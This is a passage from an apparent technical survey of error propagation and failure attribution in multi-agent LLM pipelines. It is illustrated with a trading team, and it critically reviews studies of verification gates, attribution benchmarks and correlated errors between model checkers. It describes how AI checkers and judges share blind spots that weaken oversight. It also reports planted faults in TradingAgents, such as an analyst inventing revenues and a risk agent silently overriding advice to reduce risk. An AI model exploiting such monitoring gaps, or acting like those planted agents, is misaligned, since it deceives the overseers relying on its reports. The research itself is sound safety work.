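Singh and Pawar model an error's path as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. They report an escape probability, the chance that an error gets past the gate, for each handoff: 24.6% from researcher to analyst, 48.3% from analyst to writer, and 89.3% from writer to reviewer.

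An error that survives must escape every gate, so the model multiplies the three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, or about 37 of the 346 errors. The measured rate was 16.2%, or 56 errors. One likely reason the prediction is too low is that the formula counts every caught error as removed, although the next agent may ignore the gate's note.

A more serious problem with the 89.3% is that multiplying the rates is valid only if each one counts just the errors still present when its gate runs. Suppose 100 errors enter a pipeline, an early gate removes 75, and a later gate catches 13 of the remaining 25. The later gate misses 12 of 25, an escape rate of 48%. Dividing its 13 catches by the original 100 would instead give an escape rate of 87%, but the early gate had already removed 75 of those 87 errors.

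Singh and Pawar's rates appear to be shares of all 346 original errors. On that basis, they correspond to 85, 167 and 309 errors, which match the reported rates to the last decimal. The 48.3% cannot be a share of the 85 errors that the first gate missed, since 41 of 85 is 48.2% and 42 of 85 is 49.4%. If the rates are shares of all 346, the second gate flagged 179 errors, and the first had already flagged at least 94 of them. This overlap is possible because a gate adds a note and leaves the next agent to make the change.

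On that reading, 309 errors "escaped" the last gate, yet the final reports contained only 56. Most of the others were presumably gone before the last gate ran, many because earlier gates had caught them. The last gate would have caught 37 errors. If all 37 were removed and the 56 survivors were the ones it missed, then 93 errors reached it and it missed about 60% of them. That is well below 89.3%, though it is only a rough estimate, since the gate may have flagged some of the 56 without their being corrected.

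The detection test is also evidence against a sudden loss of detectability at the end. Of the roughly 263 errors that at least one method could find in the writer's output, only 13 (5%) became undetectable after the reviewer's step. The number-matching program alone still found 67.1% of all the errors at that point. Both results are hard to reconcile with Singh and Pawar's claim that nearly 90% of the errors in the narrative are unrecoverable when an end check runs.

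Their advice to check early does not depend on the disputed rate. On either reading, the first gate caught 75.4% of all 346 errors, and it could do so just by comparing one number with another. In the detection test, errors became harder to find at the two handoffs that followed. The evidence supports a gradual fall in the detection rate from about 98% to 76%, which is a good reason to put the first gate early but not a reason to leave out a later one.

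### Reference answers and artificial errors

The gates could check figures against reference values because the questions came from a test with known answers. A fund has no such values on an ordinary trading day, so a gate could at best check figures against Norvale's filing and would have to find the right line in it. A simple program might find $200 million in the filing and accept it as this year's material costs, although it is last year's figure. The first gate missed almost a quarter of the errors even with reference values, so a gate without them would probably miss more.

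The errors were also unusually easy for a numerical gate to catch, because every one was a number and every altered amount was wrong by at least 15%. Singh and Pawar did not test differences below 5% and expect their gates to catch fewer of them, because of the 2% tolerance. A model reading Norvale's accounts could make other kinds of mistake, such as overlooking a lawsuit, treating a one-off sale as regular income, or saying that a factory had opened when it had only been announced. Numerical gates cannot catch these mistakes, and the test could not include them because its program only changed digits.

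Singh and Pawar also left out structured handoffs, which might make some of the gates unnecessary. A form recording the cost figure, the period and the page of the filing would give the reviewer the number alongside the prose. If the writer described costs as runaway, the reviewer would still have the $260 million figure and a page number to check it against. The form would not stop the researcher from entering the wrong number, but the reviewer could still check it after the report had become prose, which was when the detection rates fell.

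All of this concerns four agents in a straight line. Singh and Pawar also recommend a gate wherever parallel branches merge and another before anything enters a system's memory. In TradingAgents, this would mean checking the four analysts' reports before the researchers begin to debate, and checking each entry before it joins the decision log. The advice is a sensible extension of checking a figure before other agents build on it, but we cannot predict from Singh and Pawar's percentages how well it would work in TradingAgents.

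### A reviewer who can read only the report

A reviewer without source documents can still catch some errors. If the analyst had reported a rise from $200 million to $260 million as 3%, the reviewer could redo the calculation and object. It might also notice a false cost figure that didn't fit the revenue and profit given elsewhere in the report. But if a false number agrees with everything else in the report, the reviewer can't detect it. Careful work by the agents in between makes such agreement more likely, because the analyst calculates correctly from the wrong number and the writer removes any awkward transitions.

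Errors also grow in teams of models that can read images. *Visual Multi-Agent System* traces this to the models relying too much on text to pass on what an image shows. One agent's mistaken description then becomes the evidence for the next.

Agents that keep the original request in view can do better, at least on general knowledge. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported or false claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Some of the improvement came from deleting claims, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

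Part of this fall may come from differences between the models rather than their positions. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same averages for each model as for each position, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have written first in these runs and Llama 3 70B always third. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.3 last, the reduction was smaller, with a final score of 0.326 or 0.338 compared with 0.417 for a single agent.

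Their agents did not have source documents either, but this may not show that a reviewer can manage without them, because a language model's training already covers the topics they worked on well. A later agent can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its training, but it would probably need the filing to correct Norvale's costs for the latest quarter.

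## Which role starts an error and which repairs it

Singh and Pawar knew where each error began because they had inserted it. When agents make their own mistakes, finding the origin requires knowing the right answer at every step. Barrak (2025) made this possible in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* by giving teams of three agents multiple-choice questions and grading every agent's answer.

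### Three roles and a record of every answer

The planner agent proposes an answer. The executor agent reads that proposal and solves the question, and the critic agent then reviews the executor's answer and can replace it. The critic therefore makes the final decision.

For every question, Barrak records the answers from the planner, executor and critic and compares each with the correct one. Barrak counts a repair when a role receives a wrong answer and returns the right one, and a harm when it receives a right answer and returns a wrong one. If the final answer is wrong, Barrak uses a fixed rule to decide which role caused the error. The critic is responsible if it received a right answer from the executor and returned a wrong one. Otherwise, the executor is responsible if it received a right answer from the planner and returned a wrong one. The planner is responsible for all remaining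 failures.

Barrak used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in eight arrangements. The description of the models names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the results name Claude Sonnet 4. The questions came from three benchmarks: PythonIO, with 127 programming problems, LogiQA, with 283 logic problems, and AGIEval, with 263 questions from exams such as the SAT. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of tracking errors would work with any model.

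### Single models, simple pipelines and structured ones

Barrak compared each model working alone with two kinds of pipeline. In the simple kind, each agent receives the question and the current answer and returns a letter. The structured kind, which Barrak calls "accountable", gives the agents their roles, validates each output and passes it on in a consistent format. The differences were largest on PythonIO.

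| Planner, executor, critic | Planner's model alone | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 69.3% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 53.5% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 53.5% | 63.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 69.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 53.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
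| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 99.2% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 99.2% | 71.7% | 98.4% |

In the simple pipelines, accuracy depended almost entirely on the last model. Every team that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%, while teams that ended with GPT-4o scored about as well as GPT-4o alone. Assuming Gemini's first answers were as accurate in a team as alone, the number of correct answers fell from 126 to 91 in a pipeline that started with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o.

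The structured version prevented that loss. Barrak attributes the improvement to the accountable handoff, which is plausible for the two teams that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o. But the handoff cannot explain the rise in the Claude-only team, because Claude as planner in the structured pipelines was right in 96.1% of cases before any handoff, compared with 53.5% alone. GPT-4o was right in 89.0% of cases as planner, and the GPT-4o-only team finished at the same figure. Most of these gains probably came from the planner's new instructions or answer format.

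Structure had smaller and less consistent effects on the other benchmarks, changing accuracy by between −2.3 and +19.8 percentage points on AGIEval and between −0.1 and +3.8 on LogiQA. Barrak's conclusion that unstructured pipelines fall below a competent single model holds for Gemini on AGIEval and LogiQA, but GPT-4o and Claude both did better in a simple pipeline of three copies than alone on all three benchmarks.

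### Most surviving errors began with the planner

The planner's error rate varied with both the model and the task.

| Planner's model | PythonIO | LogiQA | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79% | 15.19% | 7.35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.94% | 22.03% | 13.43% |
| GPT-4o | 11.02% | 28.62% | 40.49% |

Barrak says that the planner caused the vast majority of the failures that no later role repaired. The AGIEval results support this once we convert the repair and harm rates into counts. These rates match only the AGIEval results, when read as shares of all the answers a role handled, although Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments.

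| Model and role | Answers handled | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, executor | 789 | 10 (1.27%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Claude, executor | 789 | 79 (10.01%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| GPT-4o, executor | 526 | 12 (2.28%) | 7 (1.33%) |
| Gemini, critic | 789 | 21 (2.66%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Claude, critic | 526 | 16 (3.04%) | 10 (1.90%) |
| GPT-4o, critic | 789 | 41 (5.20%) | 7 (0.89%) |

Across the eight teams, planners gave 377 wrong answers in 2,104 runs. Executors repaired 101 of them but made 11 right answers wrong, which left 287 errors. Critics then repaired 78 and made 19 right answers wrong, which left 228. The teams' final accuracies also imply 228 wrong answers, so the counts are very likely correct. Executors and critics introduced 30 errors in total, so at least 198 of the final 228, or 87%, began with a planner.

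This result partly reflects the rule for deciding which agent started an error. When all three agents fail on a hard question, the rule assigns the error to the planner, although the executor and the critic also had the full question and could have solved it. In a trading team, the later agents often lack the analyst's source, so they would probably repair fewer errors than Barrak's executor and critic did.

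The repair rates also depend on how many errors reached each role. Claude had more to repair as an executor because in one team it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner. If each planner made the same number of errors in all its teams, Claude still repaired the largest share of the wrong answers it received, about half, compared with about one in seven for Gemini and about one in twelve for GPT-4o. In two of its three teams, Gemini was reviewing an answer from its own model, whose mistakes it may well have shared.

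### When an extra role lowers accuracy

Suppose an analyst agent reads 1,000 figures from company filings and gets 600 right. A reviewer agent then corrects 25% of the wrong figures and spoils 5% of the right ones. It corrects 100 and spoils 30, so the team ends with 670 right figures.

Now the fund buys a better model for the analyst, which gets 900 of the 1,000 figures right. The same reviewer repairs 25 of the 100 wrong figures but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so the team ends with 880, 20 fewer than the analyst alone. The reviewer is no worse than before, but the better analyst leaves it fewer errors to repair and more right figures to spoil.

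In general, if the first agent is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, the reviewer changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

With *r* at 25% and *h* at 5%, the reviewer stops helping once the first agent is right more than 83% of the time. A fund that upgrades its analysts should therefore test its reviewer again.

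Barrak's recommended team comes close to this situation. It uses Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, based on the strengths that the repair rates suggest. On LogiQA, Gemini's plans were right 84.8% of the time on average, but the team's final answers were right only 83.75% of the time. The team matched Gemini alone on AGIEval and PythonIO and did slightly worse on LogiQA. Structured pipelines also cost about two to three times as much as single models.

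These counts weight all mistakes equally, so they, like the Sharpe ratio, can undervalue a risk agent that prevents a rare but ruinous order.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

Barrak's records show what happened in a completed run. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements of individual agents to try to predict how strongly a whole team will react to an error. They call their method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

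REPA runs a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error. A language model compares each agent's two inputs and two outputs and scores the differences from 0 to 1, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. After many such pairs, a regression estimates how changes in the incoming messages alter each agent's whole input, and how a change in that input alters the agent's output. REPA then chains these estimates in the order the agents run. To make a prediction for a new question, it needs only the size of the first disturbance and the pattern of which agents read which others' messages.

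In a simplified example with one kind of error, a false report about Norvale changes the news analyst's input by 0.8. The analyst passes on 90% of a change, the researcher 50% and the trader 50%. The predicted change in the trader's decision is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

If the trader also reads the analyst's report directly, REPA adds the change that arrives by that route.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six team structures on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted and measured reactions using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the test conditions in the same order. REPA reached 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 on the three models. A direct regression from the first disturbance to the final output, which ignored the agents in between, reached 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36. REPA had a much smaller advantage in predicting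 the size of a reaction, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression.

A builder could therefore use REPA to compare how strongly different arrangements react to an error, but not to predict how often a system will fail, because REPA predicts how far the output shifts, and a decision can shift without becoming wrong. The high correlations also need an independent check, because the model that scored the differences received details of the inserted error and an instruction to ignore them.

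In the same experiments, the accuracy of final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent that read the shared input received the false information. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the false information and the others still had the true version.

Yu and colleagues also traced damaged runs back to the agent at fault. They compared each damaged run with a healthy run of the same question, measured how much each agent's work had deteriorated, and subtracted the part explained by its inputs. This method identified the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. Restoring one selected agent's original instructions raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to a healthy team's 0.32.

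These faults were easy to see because the researchers had replaced the agent's work with a placeholder. The scoring counted any substantive output as healthy, even if it was wrong, so an analyst report that turned Norvale's $40 million order into $400 million would have passed.

### Estimating risk from the messages

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), a method designed to estimate how likely each agent's answer is to be wrong from the messages the agents exchanged. It does not require a healthy run for comparison.

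IE-Prop's estimate starts with the agent's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence or the probability its model gave to the words it wrote. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of each handoff, including what the sender wrote and how the receiver responded. It produces two adjustments to the receiver's risk, one for when the sender is correct and one for when it is wrong. IE-Prop weights the two by the sender's estimated risk, adds the result to the receiver's score and converts the total into a probability. That probability becomes the sender's risk at the next handoff.

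Suppose the trader agent's own score is −1, which corresponds to a 27% risk of error. The analyst before it has an estimated risk of 40%. The trader followed the analyst, and the network gives adjustments of −0.5 if the analyst was right and +2 if it was wrong. The weighted adjustment is

0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5

The trader's score rises to −0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 38%. If the trader had instead questioned the analyst's figure, the second adjustment might be −1.5, which would make the weighted adjustment −0.9 and reduce the trader's risk to 13%. Earlier methods assumed that a doubtful sender could only increase the receiver's risk.

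Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on four-agent teams answering school arithmetic, medical exam questions and questions about web content. They measured how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong final answer than to a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored between 0.49 and 0.89 on the arithmetic and medical questions. Reading the exchange between agents scored higher than reading only the last agent's text in 46 of 54 comparisons. In straight-line pipelines, carrying the risk forward from step to step raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

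At 0.655, a supervisor would still see many wrong decisions ranked as safer than right ones. The models were also very small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The network had to learn from runs in which every agent's answer was already labeled right or wrong, and few trading funds have such labels.

IE-Prop works only after the receiver has written its answer, but that can still be before an order reaches the broker. A fund could use the score to choose which proposed orders a person should examine. It would be unwise to use the two adjustments to explain a decision, because in two of the three team structures, the network predicted errors better when the researchers marked correct senders as wrong and wrong senders as correct. A negative adjustment is therefore poor evidence that the receiver corrected a mistake.

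### Which records an investigator needs after a loss

The investigator first has to find something that was wrong when the agents decided, such as a misread filing or a missed limit, and then trace where it entered the pipeline. The trade's profit or loss does not prove whether any agent made an error, because Norvale's shares can fall after a sensible purchase and a purchase based on a false figure can make money.

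Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, specify the records for this work:

- the task, the design of the system, and each agent's instructions and tools
- for every step, its number, the agent that acted and the complete input it received
- the agent's output, with each tool call, its arguments, its result and whether it succeeded

A trading fund would also need the exact version of each model, the holdings and limits at the time, and the order the program sent.

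Many logs omit the input each agent received. Suppose the trader again leaves 1,000 existing shares out of the Norvale holding. An investigator who sees only the trader's output cannot tell whether the trader ignored those shares or never received the figure. The trader is at fault if it ignored them; otherwise, the fault lies in an earlier step or in the program that assembled the input. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that records only outputs, and judged at least 21% of them impossible for developers to attribute reliably.

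Tool records matter for a similar reason. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, ran TradingAgents and found that two analysts reported indicator values without calling the tools that retrieve the data. The company data also included financial quarters later than the simulated date. Someone reading only the finished reports would have been unlikely to notice either problem.

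The investigator also needs a rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose the news analyst writes a false figure of $400 million and the agent assigned to verify it misses the error. Under Barrak's rule, the analyst is responsible. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because the team could still have recovered until that step failed. The investigator can use the first answer to find where the false figure entered and the second to find which check to repair. *DeFA* (2026) and *RecordRoute* (2026) describe some newer benchmark cases that have more than one accepted answer.

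### How accurate automatic attribution is

Who&When is a benchmark in which a language model must name the agent and the step that caused a failure. Its 184 failed runs come from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *FALAT* (2026), and human experts labeled the correct answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original accuracy for naming the exact step was only 25.5% in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

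Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete records from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system. Their best methods were more accurate but still far from reliable.

| What the attributing model had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, right answer known | 54% | 17% |
| Full records, right answer known | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and the ability to rerun steps, right answer known | 67% | 33% |
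| Full records, right answer unknown | 59% | 26% |

Someone investigating a trading loss will often face the conditions in the last row of the table, where the method names the wrong step about three times in four, even with full records. Errors near the beginning can be especially hard to find. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, attribution was correct for 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third. This is a problem because many of the surviving errors in Barrak's study began with the planner.

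People also find the task harder in long runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently marked each failure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps.

Higher scores on newer benchmarks can be misleading. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made by inserting errors into successful ones (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the cause of each failure certain, but the insertion can leave a trace. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on this subset beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the faulty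 step.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the agents themselves which component had failed. They planted six faults in TradingAgents, including a fundamentals analyst that invented revenues, a news analyst that reported a made-up scandal, and a risk manager that silently overrode advice to reduce risk. Each agent reviewed its own part of the session and then voted privately. The votes were more accurate than a single model reading the whole record, by up to 50 percentage points, in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of tests, one of which was TradingAgents.

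When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on the same component, often the wrong one, and questioning each other did not recover the lost accuracy. An investigator who uses agents should therefore collect their assessments separately. The advantage of doing so may be smaller in a real investigation, because the number of components selected by vote always matches the number that were actually faulty, which nobody knows after a real loss.

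## Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

Agents that judge separately can still make the same mistake if they run on the same model or on models with similar training. A checker's value to a trading team depends on how many of the analyst's errors it catches.

Suppose an analyst agent reads 1,000 figures from company filings and gets 100 of them wrong. If a checker misses 20% of the wrong figures, 20 get through, or 2% of the total. This assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to what misled the analyst. If the same confusing table headings mislead both, the checker might miss 60% of the analyst's errors, and 60 wrong figures (6%) would get through.

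A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose that, out of 100 errors, every copy of a model misses the same 50, and each copy independently misses 20% of the other 50. On average, one copy would miss 60 errors, and two copies together would still miss 52.

| Number of checkers | Errors left, independent checkers | Errors left, copies with a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
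| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |

Adding more copies never brings the total below 50. The fund can't learn this from a general test score, because a checker that catches 80% of errors in a standard test may catch only 40% of the errors this analyst makes. Testing the checker on the analyst's own past mistakes is more informative.

### How often different models make the same mistake

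Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors, but much of it remains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly 30% of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Instead, all nine were wrong on 51 items, and they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those.

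Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

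The same correlation in a pipeline would make a checker less likely to catch an analyst's mistakes. If each misreads 10% of filings, a correlation of 0.391 raises the share that both misread from 1% to about 4.5%. This estimate is rough because Kohli's models erred far more often than 10%. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a different kind of task, in which the nine models compared pairs of answers.

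*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss. Ten models that judged which of two answers was better together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two versions of one Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it.

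Forecasting is closer to a market analyst's work, and the models' errors overlapped more there. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and their errors usually have a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

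These figures do not carry over from one task to another. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of pairs of models on four tasks and found correlations ranging from −0.45 to +0.50, so a fund would have to measure the overlap on its own filings and news.

### Stronger models and similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 examined many more models to find what makes their errors alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

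| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

This measure suits a pipeline in which two agents read a figure separately and a program compares their answers. Suppose both agents misread the same 50 figures and give the same wrong value for 30 of them. The program passes those 30 and flags the other 20, even though neither agent read them correctly. A figure in a filing can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so accidental agreement should be rarer. The danger is that something in the filing misleads both agents in the same way, as the words "in thousands" above Norvale's debt table could.

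Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while being from the same company was associated with about 2 points more.

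Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

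(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, or 1.3% of all questions, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

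Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this was justified, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

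Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They call this trend concerning for any plan in which AI systems supervise one another. Their evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish why the errors converge.

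When the analyst and its checker make more similar errors, the number of errors that reach the order doesn't necessarily rise. If a weak analyst makes 200 errors in 1,000 and its checker misses 40% of them, 80 get through. If a stronger analyst makes 50 and its checker misses 80%, only 40 get through. The fund is better off with the stronger pair because the analyst makes fewer errors, but the checker now catches only 10, down from 120. A fund that still assumes the old 60% catch rate will overestimate its protection.

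### Four models and the rules of a credit agent

Someone has to decide what kind of check a rule needs before an order can be checked against it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Ordinary code can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a model wrongly assigns that decision to code, the code will pass cases that nobody has assessed.

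Rhodes asked four models from three laboratories (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) to sort 832 such conditions. Using several versions of the instructions and wording produced about 22,000 labels. Rhodes measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.99 on obvious cases but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. GPT-4o assigned 41 of these conditions to code and Llama assigned 145, a disagreement that comparing their answers makes visible. When all four models assigned a condition to code, they were right 97% of the time, but these unanimous assignments included only about a fifth of the conditions that code could settle.

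All four models were more willing to assign rules to code when tested on 73 rules from a deployed credit agent, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious to the least. They all classified 41 of the rules as suitable for code, but 7 of those needed judgement. Their agreement was therefore right only 83% of the time, compared with 67% if every rule had been assigned to code. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later was even more permissive than the original four.

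The credit agent's rules often look as if a program could check them. One forbids the agent to set "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only repeat the agent's own claim. The Norvale trader's statement that the fund would hold 4% had the same problem.

The evidence that the models err together is weaker than the 83% figure makes it look. Rhodes counted only 24 of the 73 rules as needing judgement, and 20 of those combined a part that code could settle with a part that it couldn't. If we count the mixed rules as suitable for code, at most one of the 41 unanimous labels was wrong, because Claude Opus then made only one such mistake. Rhodes's stricter count still makes sense for a safety check, since code that covers only part of a rule leaves the rest unenforced.

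Rhodes also tested whether agreement with another model could confirm that a rule was suitable for code. A program and a judge model separately decided the same cases, and Rhodes kept the conditions on which they agreed in every case used for selection. For some of these conditions the judge always gave the same verdict, so agreement was easy. Among the rest, 66.7% were truly suitable for code, compared with 62.2% before the selection, so the judge's agreement added almost no information.

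Rhodes's alternative accepts a rule only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when those fields change and gives the same result when the record is reworded. It rejected five of the seven rules that the models had wrongly agreed on. But it accepted only 20 rules, and 3 of those were wrong, so its accuracy was 85%, barely above the models' 83%. It doesn't rely on the models' opinion of the rule, but it sends many more rules to a judge. The trial used just 36 artificial records, too few to show how the method would work for a lender or a fund.

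### What a different role prompt achieves

Many agent teams use one model in several roles, and the published design of TradingAgents mostly does the same for its decisions. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested how different such roles are. Three agents on GPT-5.5 Chat had to decide whether the same evidence supported the same claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted reasonable paraphrases and inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage.

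Across 1,950 examples, the errors of the advocate and the domain expert had a correlation of 0.86. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with theirs, at 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the expert's. On one set of claims from Wikipedia, the correlation with the advocate's was only 0.29, so the instruction to doubt did make the sceptic's errors more independent on some material. But under Ji's voting rule, the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic whenever they agreed.

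Ji then had a program rewrite the role prompts and tested seven new versions on 120 examples. The best version corrected seven answers and made no correct answers wrong. The panel had previously abstained on all seven, so the new prompts made it more likely to give an answer but added no new information. Because Ji tried seven versions, a gain this small could be luck. The panel was wrong on 49 of the 120 examples with every version of the prompts.

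Risk appetite seems to be an especially weak source of variety. *MARS* (2025) gave reviewer agents conservative and aggressive personalities, much like those of TradingAgents' risk team, and found only a marginal improvement on one of the tests. The aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, and the agent that combined the reviews sometimes changed those answers to wrong ones.

Roles can be more useful for finding possibilities that one agent would overlook. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a model created five medical specialists who proposed diagnoses, challenged each other and voted. On 570 cases (fewer for some models), the team listed 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than the same model working alone, except with the smallest model, where the team did worse. A single specialist that went through the same rounds found fewer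 correct diagnoses than the model did without those rounds, so the extra rounds alone don't explain the gain.

Coburn and colleagues say that specialist roles made the agents' errors less alike, but acknowledge that running every agent on the same model remains a problem. A longer list of diagnoses can improve even when the agents share many errors, because only one specialist needs to have a good idea. Similarly, a bear researcher may well think of a risk to Norvale that the bull researcher ignored, but it may still miss a wrong debt figure if the same model misread the filing.

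### What changing the model, the method or the evidence adds

A checker that resembles the analyst can still be useful if it differs in the right way. It can differ in its training, how it works or the information it receives.

The most direct evidence concerns the models' training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a checker approves minus the accuracy of all the answers. If an analyst is right 80% of the time and 90% of the answers the checker approves are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own work, larger when it checked a related model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from another family. More accurate models were more likely than less accurate ones to approve wrong answers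 from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

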